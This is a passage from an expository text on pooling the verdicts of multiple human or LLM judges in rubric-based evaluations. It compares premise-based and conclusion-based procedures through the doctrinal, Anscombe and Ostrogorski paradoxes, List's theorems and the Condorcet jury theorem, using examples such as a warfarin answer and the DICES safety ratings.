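Several other methods also avoid contradictory results. The table applies them to the warfarin answer, with the two basic procedures for comparison.

| Method | Correctness | Warning | Suitability | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based, majority | met | met | met | pass |
| Conclusion-based, majority | not settled | not settled | not settled | fail |
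| Fixed order, overall verdict first and suitability last | met | met | not met | fail |
| Nearest consistent set | met | met | met | pass |
| Premise-based, warning needs all five votes | met | not met | met | fail |
| Premise-based, every criterion needs all five votes | not met | not met | not met | fail |

The panel can also vote on one item at a time in a fixed order, with earlier results limiting later ones. The premise-based procedure is the special case in which the criteria come first. If the panel starts with the overall verdict, the answer fails by three to two. The panel then finds the facts correct and the warning adequate, both by four to one. Only unsuitable language could then explain why the answer failed, so the panel has to record suitability as "not met" even though four judges marked it "met". If the warning came last, the panel would have to record the warning as "not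 met" instead. An evaluator who uses this method should therefore have a reason for the order and fix it before seeing any verdicts.

The nearest-consistent-set method chooses, from all the combinations of verdicts that obey the decision rule, the one that contradicts the fewest individual votes. Passing the warfarin answer with every criterion met contradicts six votes: three objections and three overall "fail" verdicts. Failing it on suitability alone contradicts eight: four "met" votes on suitability, one objection to each of the other two criteria, and two overall "pass" verdicts. The method therefore passes the answer, keeping the large majorities on the criteria and overruling the narrow majority on the overall verdict.

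The method can produce a tie. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to the contract case, where every majority is two to one. Finding the defendant liable, denying liability for lack of a contract, and denying it for lack of a breach each contradict four votes. The court would need a separate rule to choose among them.

Camps and colleagues propose a related method in which a statement takes on the support of any argument that implies it, and an argument has as much support as its least supported premise. "The answer fails" starts with the support of 60% of the judges and "the answer passes" with 40%. But "the answer passes" follows from three statements, each of which 80% of the judges accept, so its support rises to 80% and the answer passes. In the contract case, every statement and its negation end up with two-thirds support, so the method leaves them all undecided.

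An evaluator can also require more than a simple majority for each verdict. List and Pettit cite List's theorem that a panel never contradicts itself if it accepts a statement only when more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the judges support it, where *k* is the number of items. The warfarin rubric has four items, counting the overall verdict, so a statement needs more than three-quarters of the votes. Each of the three criteria gets four votes out of five, which is enough, but neither "pass" nor "fail" gets that many. If the panel also accepts what follows from its verdicts on the criteria, the answer passes. In the contract case, a statement needs more than two-thirds of the votes, so the court can't settle anything.

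A panel can always reach a result if it sets a quota only for "met" and treats every criterion that falls short as "not met". If "met" needs all five votes on every criterion, and passing overall also needs all five, the two pooling orders always agree, because under either order an answer passes only if every judge marks every criterion "met". This rule gives up systematicity, since "met" needs five votes and "not met" needs only one. It is also strict. If five judges each wrongly failed each of three criteria 5% of the time, with independent errors, the panel would reject 54% of sound answers, compared with 14% for a single judge.

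An option with fewer drawbacks is to set a different quota for each criterion. The evaluator could require five "met" votes for the ibuprofen warning but only three for suitability. Judge 4's objection to the warning would then be enough to fail the answer, while Judge 5's complaint about vocabulary would not. If the rubric lists violations instead, the evaluator could record a dangerous violation when only one or two judges report it.

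List and Pettit also consider giving one person the authority to settle conflicts, or having the panel discuss the case until its members' views are closer. The members don't have to agree fully. Majority verdicts are always coherent if an odd number of judges can stand in a line so that, for every item, all who say yes are on one side and all who say no are on the other. The panel's verdicts are then those of the judge in the middle. Judges 3, 4 and 5 can't form such a line, because each is the only one to object to some item and would have to stand at an end, and a line has only two ends.

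### When most raters find a conversation unsafe for different reasons

In safety evaluation, the criteria often describe violations, and a single violation makes the output unsafe. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had many people rate the same conversations in this way. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. The smaller of the dataset's two sets has 350 conversations, each with ratings from the 104 people in the United States who remained after the researchers removed 19 low-quality raters.

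The raters answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political affiliation and policy violations. The researchers counted a rater's overall rating of a conversation as unsafe if the rater answered "yes" to at least one question, unsure if there was no "yes" but at least one "unsure", and safe if every answer was "no". Of the 36,400 overall ratings, just over 60% were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. Taking the majority of these ratings is a conclusion-based procedure.

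Consider five raters and three possible violations.

| | Harmful content | Unfair bias | Misinformation | Overall verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | yes | no | no | unsafe |
| Rater B | no | yes | no | unsafe |
| Rater C | no | no | yes | unsafe |
| Rater D | no | no | no | safe |
| Rater E | no | no | no | safe |
| Majority | no | no | no | unsafe |

Three of the five raters find the conversation unsafe, but four of the five reject each violation, so the premise-based procedure would call it safe. The gap can be much larger with more questions. If 104 raters each answered "yes" to one of 16 questions, with those answers spread as evenly as possible, every rater would judge the conversation unsafe, but no question would have more than seven "yes" answers.

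Without reading such a conversation, it is hard to tell whether the three raters each raised a false alarm or all noticed the same bad remark and put it under different criteria. For example, one rater might treat an insult as harmful content and another might treat it as bias. In the second case, the split comes from the rubric, and the raters agree more than they appear to in the table.

Grouping related questions can reveal this kind of agreement. If three of five raters each answer "yes" to a different question about bias, no single question has a majority, but most raters have reported some kind of bias. Aroyo and colleagues provide combined ratings for harmful content, bias and policy violations, using the same at-least-one-"yes" rule for each group. An evaluator can therefore pool by question, by group or by overall verdict. Pooling at a broader level can add a majority for "unsafe"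 but can't remove one, because everyone who answered "yes" to a question also counts as a "yes" for its group.

When Aroyo and colleagues present the overall ratings, they don't count the conversations that a majority of raters found unsafe overall but no majority found unsafe on any single question. Other researchers could calculate this number from the released data, which include each rater's answers to the separate questions.

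The raters' majority verdicts differ from safety experts' labels on 34% of the conversations. In 30% of all conversations, the expert label was unsafe and the majority verdict was safe. The opposite happened in 4%. Pooling by question couldn't reduce the 30%, because any conversation with a majority of "yes" answers on one question already has a majority of "unsafe" ratings. It could reduce only the 4%, and it might increase the 30%.

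### Why averaging avoids the paradox

The order of pooling makes no difference if every step is a weighted average. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the score that judge *i* gives on criterion *j*, *a*ᵢ the weight of that judge and *w*ⱼ the weight of that criterion. Then:

Σⱼ *w*ⱼ (Σᵢ *a*ᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ) = Σⱼ Σᵢ *w*ⱼ *a*ᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ
= Σᵢ *a*ᵢ (Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ)

The expression before the equals sign on the first line pools the judges on each criterion and then combines the criteria. The last line computes each judge's total score and then pools the judges. Both add the same products in a different order.

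If "met" counts as 1 and "not met" as 0, each criterion in the warfarin table averages 0.8 across the five judges, so the premise-based score is 0.8. Two judges average 1 across the criteria and three average 0.67, so the conclusion-based score is also 0.8.

The proof assumes the same criterion weights for every judge, the same judge weights for every criterion, and a score in every cell. Leaving out a criterion that a judge can't assess breaks the last condition. Suppose one judge scores two criteria 1 and 0, while another scores the first criterion 1 and can't assess the second. With equal weights, averaging by criterion first gives 1 and 0, for an overall score of 0.5. Averaging by judge first gives 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of 0.75.

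When the weights are fixed and the table is complete, a conflict can only arise if some step isn't an average, such as a vote, a cut-off or a minimum. Suppose an answer needs a score of 0.7 to pass. If the evaluator applies this cut-off once, to the pooled score of 0.8, the warfarin answer passes whichever order the scores are averaged in. But if the evaluator applies the cut-off to each judge's score and then takes a vote, the answer fails because the scores from Judges 3, 4 and 5 are below 0.7. The evaluator can avoid the conflict by averaging all the scores before applying the cut-off.

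Pooling by criterion and pooling by overall verdict don't always conflict when scores are combined by a vote or a minimum. For example, the two methods agree if every judge must accept every criterion. Averaging lets strong criteria offset weak ones, and it also lets one unusually harsh or lenient judge move the score.

*DLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of legal consultations, uses the median of three judges' scores for this reason. A single extreme judge can't pull the median far. On the two parts of the rubric that need the most professional judgement, more than half of the scores would change by over 0.05 if the benchmark used the mean instead. But because the median isn't a weighted average, the result again depends on the pooling order. In the warfarin table, the median on every criterion is 1, so the total is 1, but the median of the judges' total scores is 0.67.

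### Pooling by criterion in practice

In *Polistemics*, Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026) use a premise-based procedure to test how well LLMs explain the positions of political parties. They gave three models evidence about party positions in the 2025 German and Dutch elections. In some versions, the evidence was missing, vague, contradictory, mixed with irrelevant passages or replaced with an opposing party's position. Three smaller LLMs then judged each reply.

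The judges answer only yes-or-no questions about what the reply contains, such as whether it praises the party's position or expresses doubt. A scoring rule turns each answer into a pass or a fail. This separation is useful because the right behaviour depends on the evidence. For example, a reply should express doubt when the evidence is vague but not when it is clear. The judges don't have to decide how much doubt is appropriate, and the evaluator can change the scoring rule without asking them again.

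Peters and colleagues combine the results in this order:

1. Take the majority of the three judges on each question.
2. Calculate how often the model passes each question.
3. Combine the questions into scores for faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality and appropriate confidence.
4. Average these three scores for each version of the evidence.
5. Take the geometric mean across the versions, to penalise a serious weakness in any one of them.

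Because the first step is a vote, the result depends on how the objections are spread across the questions. Suppose three judges each answer the same three questions about a reply, and three of their nine answers are objections. If each objection concerns a different question, every question passes by two to one and the reply scores 100%. If all three concern the same question, that question fails and the reply scores 67%. Averaging the judges' own scores would give 67% in both cases.

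In the German test, the final scores were 91.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 91.3% for GPT-5.4 and 86.6% for Qwen3.6 Flash. The top two are only 0.5 percentage points apart, so a different way of pooling the judges could change their order.

*Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) also takes the majority of three LLM judges on each assertion it checks. In the 22.1% of cases where Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed, the vote of the third judge, GPT-5.4 Thinking, decided the result.

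*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) instead uses a conclusion-based procedure to decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. Its five judges work from differently worded prompts that contain the same eligibility policy. Each gives an overall verdict, and a patient counts as eligible if at least three judges say so. If any judge fails to give a clear verdict, the case gets no label. The final labels were 278 eligible and 274 ineligible. When a majority finds a patient ineligible, however, the vote count doesn't show whether the judges had the same reason. If three judges each thought the patient failed a different requirement, and the other two thought the patient met them all, the majority verdict would be ineligible even though at least four of the five judges thought the patient met each requirement.

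## When majorities on the criteria support or contradict the overall verdict

Evaluators often publish how many judges marked each criterion "met" without showing how each judge voted. Under an all-must-pass rule, a reader can often tell from these totals alone whether the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures agree.

### What the vote totals show

Suppose a rubric has *k* criteria. Let *p*ⱼ be the share of judges who mark criterion *j* "met", and let *a* be the share who mark every criterion "met" and therefore pass the answer. Then *a* must lie in this range:

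1 − [(1 − *p*₁) + … + (1 − *p*ₖ)] ≤ *a* ≤ min(*p*₁, …, *p*ₖ)

The upper limit holds because every judge who passes the answer also accepts the criterion that the fewest judges accept. The lower limit holds because every judge who fails the answer objects to at least one criterion, so the share of judges who fail it is at most the sum of the shares who object to each criterion. It equals that sum when no judge objects to more than one criterion and is smaller otherwise.

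In the warfarin table, 80% of the judges accept each of the three criteria, so the share who pass the answer must be between 40% and 80%. It is 40%, the lowest possible, because no judge objected to more than one criterion.

The upper limit means that the two procedures can conflict in only one direction. If any criterion lacks a majority, most judges fail the answer too, so both procedures fail it. The lower limit guarantees that both procedures pass the answer when the shares of judges objecting to each criterion add up to less than one half. Three criteria with more than 5/6 support each therefore can't produce a conflict, because fewer than 1/6 of the judges object to each. Support of exactly 5/6 isn't enough. If three judges on a panel of six each object to a different criterion, every criterion has 5/6 support, but the judges split three to three on the answer.

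For *k* criteria with equal support, the guarantee requires each to have more than 1 − 1/(2*k*) support, which is 75% for two criteria and 95% for ten. Criteria with unequal support can also qualify. For example, support of 95%, 90% and 70% is enough because the objections add up to 45%, which is less than half.

A reader who has the whole table can check it in three steps:

1. If any criterion lacks a majority of "met" votes, both procedures fail the answer.
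2. If every criterion has a majority, count all the "not met" votes in the table. If there are fewer than half as many as there are judges, both procedures pass the answer.
3. Otherwise, count the judges who gave at least one "not met". If they are more than half the panel, the procedures conflict. If they are fewer than half, both procedures pass the answer.

The warfarin table has three "not met" votes and five judges, so it goes to the third step, which shows that three of the five judges objected. If two more judges joined the panel and voted "met" on every criterion, there would be three "not met" votes and seven judges, and the second step would decide the verdict.

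*The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) gives a more general reason why conflict occurs in only one direction. Grandi proves that when an odd number of voters each follow a logical rule, the majority result always follows it too if the rule can be broken down into conditions that each involve at most two items. If the rule can't be broken down this way, some set of votes will produce a majority result that violates it.

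The all-must-pass rule includes conditions on two items and conditions on three or more. "If the answer passes, it gives the needed warning" involves two items. Majority votes can't violate it unless some judge does, because if most judges passed the answer and most marked the warning "not met", at least one judge did both. "If the answer meets every criterion, it passes" involves all the criteria and the overall verdict, which makes three items even with only two criteria. Majority votes can violate this condition even when no judge does, because no single judge has to be in all three majorities.

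### Nested and scattered dissent

The result depends on how much the objections overlap, within the range that the totals allow. Dissent is nested if the criteria can be put in an order such that everyone who objects to one criterion also objects to all the later ones. For example, one judge might object only to the warning, while a stricter judge objects to the warning and the vocabulary. Everyone who fails the answer then objects to its least popular criterion. If a majority approves that criterion, a majority also passes the answer, so the majorities on the criteria don't conflict with the overall verdict.

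Dissent is scattered when different judges object to different criteria. In the most extreme case, no judge objects to more than one criterion, and *a* falls to its lower limit. Dissent is independent, an intermediate case, when a judge who objects to one criterion is neither more nor less likely to object to another. The expected share of judges who pass everything is then the product of the criteria's support levels. The table shows this share when each criterion has 80% support.

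| Number of criteria | Nested dissent | Independent dissent | No judge objects twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| 3 | 80% | 51% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 20% |
| 5 | 80% | 33% | 0% |

If four in five judges accept each criterion, dissent is independent across criteria, and a judge must accept every criterion to accept the answer, then adding a fourth criterion turns a narrow majority for the answer into a minority.

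In a long rubric, chance overlap between judges' objections does little to prevent conflict between the majorities on the criteria and the majority on the overall verdict. If no judge objects to more than one of ten criteria, each criterion needs 95% support for a majority of judges to pass the output on all ten. If judges' objections to different criteria are independent, each criterion still needs about 93%. The required support falls much further only when the same judges tend to object to several criteria more often than chance would produce.

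This tendency could arise because some judges are stricter than others, but differences between physicians explained very little of the variance in the HealthBench verdicts. A halo effect could also cause it. Asking the judge about each criterion separately reduces that effect, so it may also spread dissenting votes across more judges and make conflict more common. A low conflict rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean the grading was careful.

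### Judges who can stand in a line

Nesting is closely related to unidimensional alignment, the term List (2002) uses in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* for judges who can be lined up so that, for each item, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. This alignment guarantees coherent majority verdicts. With an odd number of judges, a majority starting from either end of the line must include the middle judge, so the panel's verdicts match that judge's. With an even number, the panel accepts whatever both middle judges accept, and leaves an item unsettled only if the vote is tied.

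Suppose the rule is all-must-pass and at least one judge passes the answer. The judges who pass it must stand together at one end, say the right. Nobody who objects to a criterion can stand among them, so the objectors to each criterion form a group that starts at the left end. The larger of any two such groups contains the smaller, so the dissent is nested.

If no judge passes the answer, every judge objects to at least one criterion, so the groups of objectors together cover the whole line. Some groups can start from the left end and others from the right. With an odd number of judges, one of these groups must contain more than half the panel. A majority therefore fails the criterion that group objects to, and both procedures fail the answer.

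Alignment is enough to prevent conflict, but List points out that it isn't necessary. In the seven-judge version of the warfarin panel, three judges each still object to a different criterion. They can't form such a line with the four who accept everything, but those four are a majority, so both procedures pass the answer.

List also proves that, when alignment holds, majority voting on each item is the only method that treats all judges alike and all items alike and gives coherent results, though it leaves ties unsettled. This is consistent with his impossibility theorem with Pettit, because that theorem requires a method to work for every possible combination of verdicts, and alignment excludes the combinations that lead to incoherent results.

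In *Majority voting on restricted domains*, Dietrich and List (2010) find several other conditions that make majority verdicts consistent. Some order the propositions instead of the judges, and the most general doesn't use an order. Others allow a different order for each topic, since a person can be left-wing on social questions and right-wing on economic ones. Similarly, a judge might be strict about medical facts but relaxed about style.

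But separate orders don't protect an overall verdict that depends on both topics. Suppose two of five judges object to a medical criterion, and two others object to a style criterion. The dissent on each topic is trivially nested, and each criterion passes by three to two, but only one judge passes the answer on both. List's extension to several orders requires that the groups of items share no basic proposition. A rubric with separate verdicts on safety and style could meet this requirement, but one with an all-must-pass verdict on both could not.

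Dietrich and List also show that other methods offer limited help when these conditions fail. An evaluator might want a method that gives consistent results, treats all judges alike, and reverses the panel's verdict on an item if every judge's vote on it is reversed. On almost any interesting set of possible votes, only majority voting can have all three properties, so if it gives contradictory results, the evaluator has to give up one of them.

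### When an answer needs to meet only most of the criteria

Many rubrics pass an answer that meets most of the criteria. A single objection then matters less, but the two procedures can conflict in either direction. Suppose an answer must meet at least two of three criteria, and five judges give these verdicts.

| | Factually correct | Gives the needed warning | Suits the reader | Overall verdict |
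|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | met | met | not met | pass |
| Judge 2 | met | not met | met | pass |
| Judge 3 | not met | met | met | pass |
| Judge 4 | not met | not met | not met | fail |
| Judge 5 | not met | not met | not met | fail |
| Majority | not met | not met | not met | pass |

Every criterion fails by three votes to two, so the answer fails under the premise-based procedure. It passes under the conclusion-based procedure, also by three to two. Judges 1, 2 and 3 only just pass the answer, while Judges 4 and 5 reject it completely. This difference affects the votes on the criteria but not the vote on the overall verdict.

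This is a version of the Ostrogorski paradox. Grandi recounts that Ostrogorski wrote in 1902 in support of procedures inspired by direct democracy, and that Rae and Daudt named the paradox in 1976. In its political form, each voter supports the party they agree with on most issues, yet the winning party can hold the minority position on most issues, or even on all of them. Electing a party corresponds to the conclusion-based procedure, and voting on each issue corresponds to the premise-based one.

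Grandi gives an example of the opposite conflict. Two of five voters accept all three issues, and the other three voters each accept only one issue, different for each voter. Every issue passes by three to two. But the same three voters each reject most of the issues, so the overall verdict is a rejection by three to two.

### Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths

The table above is also an example of a paradox that the philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe described in 1976, in which most voters are on the losing side of most votes. The panel marks every criterion "not met", but judges 1, 2 and 3 each disagree with it on two criteria, so three of the five judges disagree with most of its criterion verdicts.

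Anscombe's paradox can also occur when the two procedures agree. If every verdict in the "suits the reader" column is reversed, Judges 1, 2 and 3 are still outvoted on two criteria each, but now only Judge 1 passes the answer. The panel finds one criterion met and two not met, so both procedures fail the answer. An evaluator who sent the pooled criterion verdicts to the developer would still be giving feedback that most of the judges disagreed with on two of the three criteria.

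Wagner (1983), in *Anscombe's paradox and the rule of three-fourths*, shows that if the winning side gets at least three-fourths of the votes on average across the questions, most voters can't be on the losing side of most questions.

The proof only involves counting votes. With *n* judges and *k* criteria, there are *nk* votes. If the winning sides get at least three-fourths of them, the losing sides get at most *nk*/4. For the paradox to occur, more than *n*/2 judges would each have to lose on more than *k*/2 criteria, and that requires more than *nk*/4 losing votes. The three-fourths condition applies to the total, so the vote on one criterion can be close if the others are lopsided enough.

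In a small panel, less agreement is enough to rule out the paradox. With five judges and three criteria, the paradox requires at least three judges to be outvoted on at least two criteria each, so at least six of the fifteen votes must be on the losing side. It therefore can't occur when the average majority across the criteria is above 60%.

The rule of three-fourths doesn't always prevent the overall verdict from contradicting the majorities on the criteria. Under a most-criteria-met rule, it prevents a contradiction if the panel's verdict is the same on every criterion, because a contradiction would then mean that most judges were in the minority on most criteria. It doesn't guarantee this if the panel's verdicts are mixed. In Grandi's simplest example of the Ostrogorski paradox, one of three voters accepts only the first issue, another accepts only the third, and the last accepts both.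 Nobody accepts the second. The majorities are 67%, 100% and 67%, and their average of 78% is above three-fourths. Two of the three issues pass, but only one of the three voters accepts most of the issues.

A similar count gives a test that does protect the overall verdict, for any rule that requires a minimum number of criteria. Suppose an answer fails if it misses at least *m* criteria. Both procedures pass it if the objecting shares add up to less than *m*/2:

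- For half or more of the judges to fail the answer, each of them would have to make at least *m* objections, so the objecting shares would add up to at least *m*/2.
- For the pooled criterion verdicts to fail the answer, at least half of the judges would have to object to each of *m* criteria, which would also bring the total to at least *m*/2.

All-must-pass is the case where *m* is 1. The test requires average support above 1 − *m*/(2*k*). With ten criteria, the threshold is 95% if an answer must meet all ten, 85% if it must meet eight and 75% if it must meet six. By the same reasoning, the answer is certain to fail when the supporting shares add up to less than half the number of criteria required. Between these two limits, the evaluator needs each judge's verdicts to tell whether the procedures conflict.

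### How often the procedures conflict

The conditions so far apply to a table of verdicts that already exists. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002), a working paper, calculates how likely a conflict is when no one has voted yet. The published version is *The probability of inconsistencies in complex collective decisions* (2005). In List's model, judges vote independently, and the probability of giving a particular combination of verdicts is the same for every judge.

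With two criteria and an all-must-pass rule, each judge can give four combinations of verdicts. If these are equally likely, the probability of a conflict is 9% for three judges and 22% for eleven. It approaches 25% as the panel grows, because each criterion gets a majority half the time and both do a quarter of the time, but only about a quarter of the judges in a large panel accept both criteria, so a majority almost never accepts the answer.

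In large panels, a small change in the judges' tendencies can greatly change the probability of a conflict. List compares judges who have a 49% chance of accepting both criteria with judges who have a 51% chance. In both cases, each judge has a 20% chance of accepting only the first criterion and a 20% chance of accepting only the second. With three judges, the probability of a conflict is about 12% in both cases. With 1,501 judges, it is 78% when the chance of accepting both criteria is 49%, and 22% when that chance is 51%.

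List then assumes that each criterion is in fact either met or not met, and that each judge has the same probability *p* of being right about each one. The judge's errors on different criteria are independent. If all *k* criteria are truly met, each is likely to get about *p* of the votes, while about *p*ᵏ of the judges pass the answer. These estimates become more reliable as the panel grows. A conflict is therefore nearly certain in a large panel if *p* is more than 1/2 but *p*ᵏ is less than 1/2. Solving *p*ᵏ = 1/2 gives the upper threshold:

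*p* = 2^(−1/*k*)

The threshold is 0.71 for two criteria, 0.79 for three, 0.93 for ten and 0.98 for thirty. Above it, the probability of a conflict falls towards zero as the panel grows. The probability also falls towards zero if at least one criterion is truly unmet and judges are right more than half the time, because a large panel will then almost certainly mark that criterion "not met".

If judges are 90% accurate, a large panel would rarely produce a conflict on a sound answer with three criteria, but would nearly always produce one with ten. List contrasts this with Condorcet's election paradox. If voters are even slightly more likely to put the best option first than any other, the probability of a majority cycle falls towards zero as the number of voters grows.

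Most grading panels are small, but the probability of a conflict is easy to calculate for them too. Let *M*(*x*) be the probability that most judges on the panel say yes when each does so with probability *x*. A sound answer passes under the premise-based procedure with probability *M*(*p*)ᵏ and under the conclusion-based procedure with probability *M*(*p*ᵏ). Since every answer that passes under the conclusion-based procedure also passes under the premise-based one, the probability of a conflict is the difference, *M*(*p*)ᵏ − *M*(*p*ᵏ).

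| Accuracy on each criterion | 3 criteria, 3 judges | 3 criteria, 5 judges | 10 criteria, 3 judges | 10 criteria, 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 31% | 30% | 54% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 47% | 68% |
| 95% | 3% | 2% | 28% | 31% |

Adding judges often makes the majorities on the criteria more likely to contradict the majority's overall verdict. If an answer meets all ten criteria and each judge is 90% accurate on each one, moving from three judges to five makes the majority verdict on each criterion more reliable, but each judge is still likely to make at least one mistake and fail the answer.

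These figures apply only to sound answers. If an answer actually fails one of the ten criteria, five judges with 90% accuracy produce a conflict only 0.7% of the time, compared with 68% when it meets all ten. The conflict rate depends heavily on how many of the graded outputs are sound, so comparing two models' conflict rates may mostly be comparing how good the models are.

The same calculation applies to rubrics that list violations, with a safe output in place of a sound one. With 16 safety questions, as in DICES, most of a large group would rate a safe conversation unsafe if each rater wrongly answered "yes" to each question more than about 4% of the time and the errors were independent. Yet a majority would still answer "no" to each question as long as the error rate was below one half.

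Real judges' errors are unlikely to be fully independent, and List stresses how much his results depend on assuming independence. If each judge is either right about every criterion or wrong about every criterion, the procedures never conflict. Similarity between judges also reduces conflict. Repeated runs of the same LLM gave nearly identical verdicts in Wang and colleagues' test, so a panel of them behaves almost like a single judge, whose criterion verdicts and computed verdict always agree. But if each judge tends to find fault on a different criterion, conflict can be more common than the table suggests.

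List cites a study by Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker of votes on three environmental propositions in California in 1990. Voters approved two and rejected the third, but fewer than 6% of the sampled voters had chosen that combination. If approving a further proposal had depended on exactly that combination, the premise-based procedure would have approved the proposal against the views of more than 94% of the sample. List calls this evidence anecdotal. Nobody had asked the voters for an overall verdict, and the propositions weren't criteria for one.

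List's model also assumes that all judges have the same tendencies, which is unlikely for a panel of physicians or of different LLMs. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop this assumption by using smoothed analysis, a method from computer science that combines a worst case with random noise. An adversary chooses each judge's tendencies from a permitted set to make conflict as likely as possible, and each judge then votes randomly and independently according to those tendencies. The permitted tendencies must give every combination of criterion verdicts some chance of occurring.

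Liu and Xia prove that, as the number of judges *n* grows, the highest probability of conflict the adversary can achieve is zero, shrinks exponentially, shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, or stays above some fixed level. It is zero only when no possible set of votes produces a conflict, as with a single judge. The 1/√*n* pattern occurs only when the overall verdict depends on one criterion alone. If two or more criteria matter, conflict therefore either disappears quickly as the panel grows or persists. The same four patterns apply to the lowest probability the adversary can achieve.

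The outcome depends on the average of the judges' tendencies, because the votes of a large panel stay close to that average. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, with two criteria and majority voting, the adversary must give each judge either a 64% or a 70% chance of accepting both criteria. The average is then always well above one half, and the probability of conflict falls exponentially as the panel grows. In another example, the chance is either 25% or 32%, and conflict persists whatever the adversary chooses. Simulations with a million runs for each choice of tendencies were consistent with the theory.

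The theorem covers any decision rule and any quota of votes, whereas List considered majority voting with the all-must-pass and any-one-suffices rules. It also settles borderline cases that List's proofs left open. For example, List's calculations suggested that the probability of a conflict approaches 25% when all combinations are equally likely, and Liu and Xia prove that it doesn't fall to zero. Their theorem doesn't specify the fixed level, which could be 1% or 60%. An evaluator with three or five judges will learn more by counting the conflicts in a sample of graded outputs.

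## Which pooling order gets the right answer more often

To work out which procedure to trust when the two conflict, suppose that every criterion has a true answer, met or unmet, and that the decision rule is all-must-pass. An output is sound if it truly meets every criterion and faulty if it doesn't. A procedure can err by passing a faulty output (a false pass) or by failing a sound one (a false rejection).

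### Condorcet's jury theorem

The comparison starts from a theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of judges answer the same yes-or-no question, their errors are independent, and each is equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half. Then the majority verdict of three or more judges is more likely to be right than any one judge's, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows. If each judge is 70% accurate, the majority is right 78% of the time with three judges, 84% with five and 92% with eleven.

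When *p* is below one half, the same arithmetic makes the panel's majority less accurate than a single judge. If five independent judges each recognised 14% of overlong replies, as one of Rao and Callison-Burch's LLM judges did, a majority would recognise only about 2%.

### Five judges and two criteria

Suppose five judges grade the warfarin answer on two criteria, whether it is factually correct and whether it gives the needed warning. Each judge is right about each criterion 70% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The probability *M*(*x*) that most of the five say yes, when each does so with probability *x*, is:

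*M*(*x*) = 10*x*³(1 − *x*)² + 5*x*⁴(1 − *x*) + *x*⁵

Under the premise-based procedure, the majority is right about any one criterion with probability *M*(0.7) = 0.837 and wrong with probability 0.163. The answer passes if the majority marks both criteria "met":

- If both criteria are truly met, it passes with probability 0.837² = 0.700.
- If only one is met, it passes with probability 0.837 × 0.163 = 0.136, so the panel is right with probability 0.864.
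- If neither is met, it passes with probability 0.163² = 0.027, so the panel is right with probability 0.973.

The conclusion-based procedure gives these results:

- If both criteria are met, each judge passes the answer with probability 0.7² = 0.49, and the panel passes it with probability *M*(0.49) = 0.481.
- If only one is met, each judge passes it with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the panel with probability *M*(0.21) = 0.066. The panel is right with probability 0.934.
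- If neither is met, each judge passes it with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and the panel with probability *M*(0.09) = 0.006. The panel is right with probability 0.994.

| Criteria truly met | One judge is right | Premise-based panel is right | Conclusion-based panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 49% | 70% | 48% |
| One | 79% | 86% | 93% |
| Neither | 91% | 97% | 99% |

The jury theorem explains the pattern. Each judge is right about each criterion more than half the time, so pooling by criterion always helps. But a judge must be right about both criteria to pass a sound answer, which happens only 49% of the time, so pooling overall verdicts makes the panel slightly worse than a single judge on sound answers, though much better on faulty ones.

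The premise-based procedure therefore accepts more good outputs, and the conclusion-based one lets fewer bad outputs through. Greater leniency explains only part of the difference. An evaluator could make the conclusion-based procedure more lenient by passing any answer that at least two of the five judges pass, but it would then accept 28% of answers that fail one criterion, along with 80% of sound answers. Choosing at random between the two-vote and three-vote versions could lower false passes to the premise-based rate of 14%, but would accept only 58% of sound answers, compared with 70% under the premise-based procedure. Pooling by criterion does better because it uses information that each judge's overall verdict leaves out.

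### How base rates and error costs decide

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 outputs are sound and the other 100 each fail one criterion. The premise-based procedure passes about 630 sound outputs and 14 faulty ones, while the conclusion-based procedure passes about 433 sound outputs and 7 faulty ones. Switching to the conclusion-based procedure therefore stops 7 more faulty outputs but rejects 197 more sound ones, or about 28 for each faulty output stopped. That trade-off is not worthwhile if a false pass means a clumsy paragraph, but it may be if a false pass leads a man on warfarin to take ibuprofen.

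If half of the outputs are sound, the number of sound outputs the conclusion-based procedure wrongly rejects for each extra unsound output it catches drops to about 3. If both errors are equally bad, this procedure is better only when fewer than about 24% of outputs are sound.

The conclusion-based procedure rejects more sound outputs as the number of criteria grows. With ten criteria and five judges who are each 90% accurate, the premise-based procedure passes 92% of sound outputs and the conclusion-based one only 23%. They pass 0.8% and 0.05%, respectively, of outputs that fail one criterion. If half of the outputs are sound, the conclusion-based procedure rejects about 93 extra sound outputs for each extra faulty one it stops. For long rubrics, it is therefore justified only if passing a faulty output is far worse than rejecting a sound one.

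In *Democracy and Argument*, a short version of their 2006 article, Bovens and Rabinowicz compare the procedures across many such cases. Their example is a university department that grants tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. They vary the number of judges, each judge's accuracy, and the probability that a candidate meets each standard, and they count both kinds of error equally. The premise-based procedure does better across most of the range. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better when there are few judges, when they are not very accurate, and when most candidates fall short.

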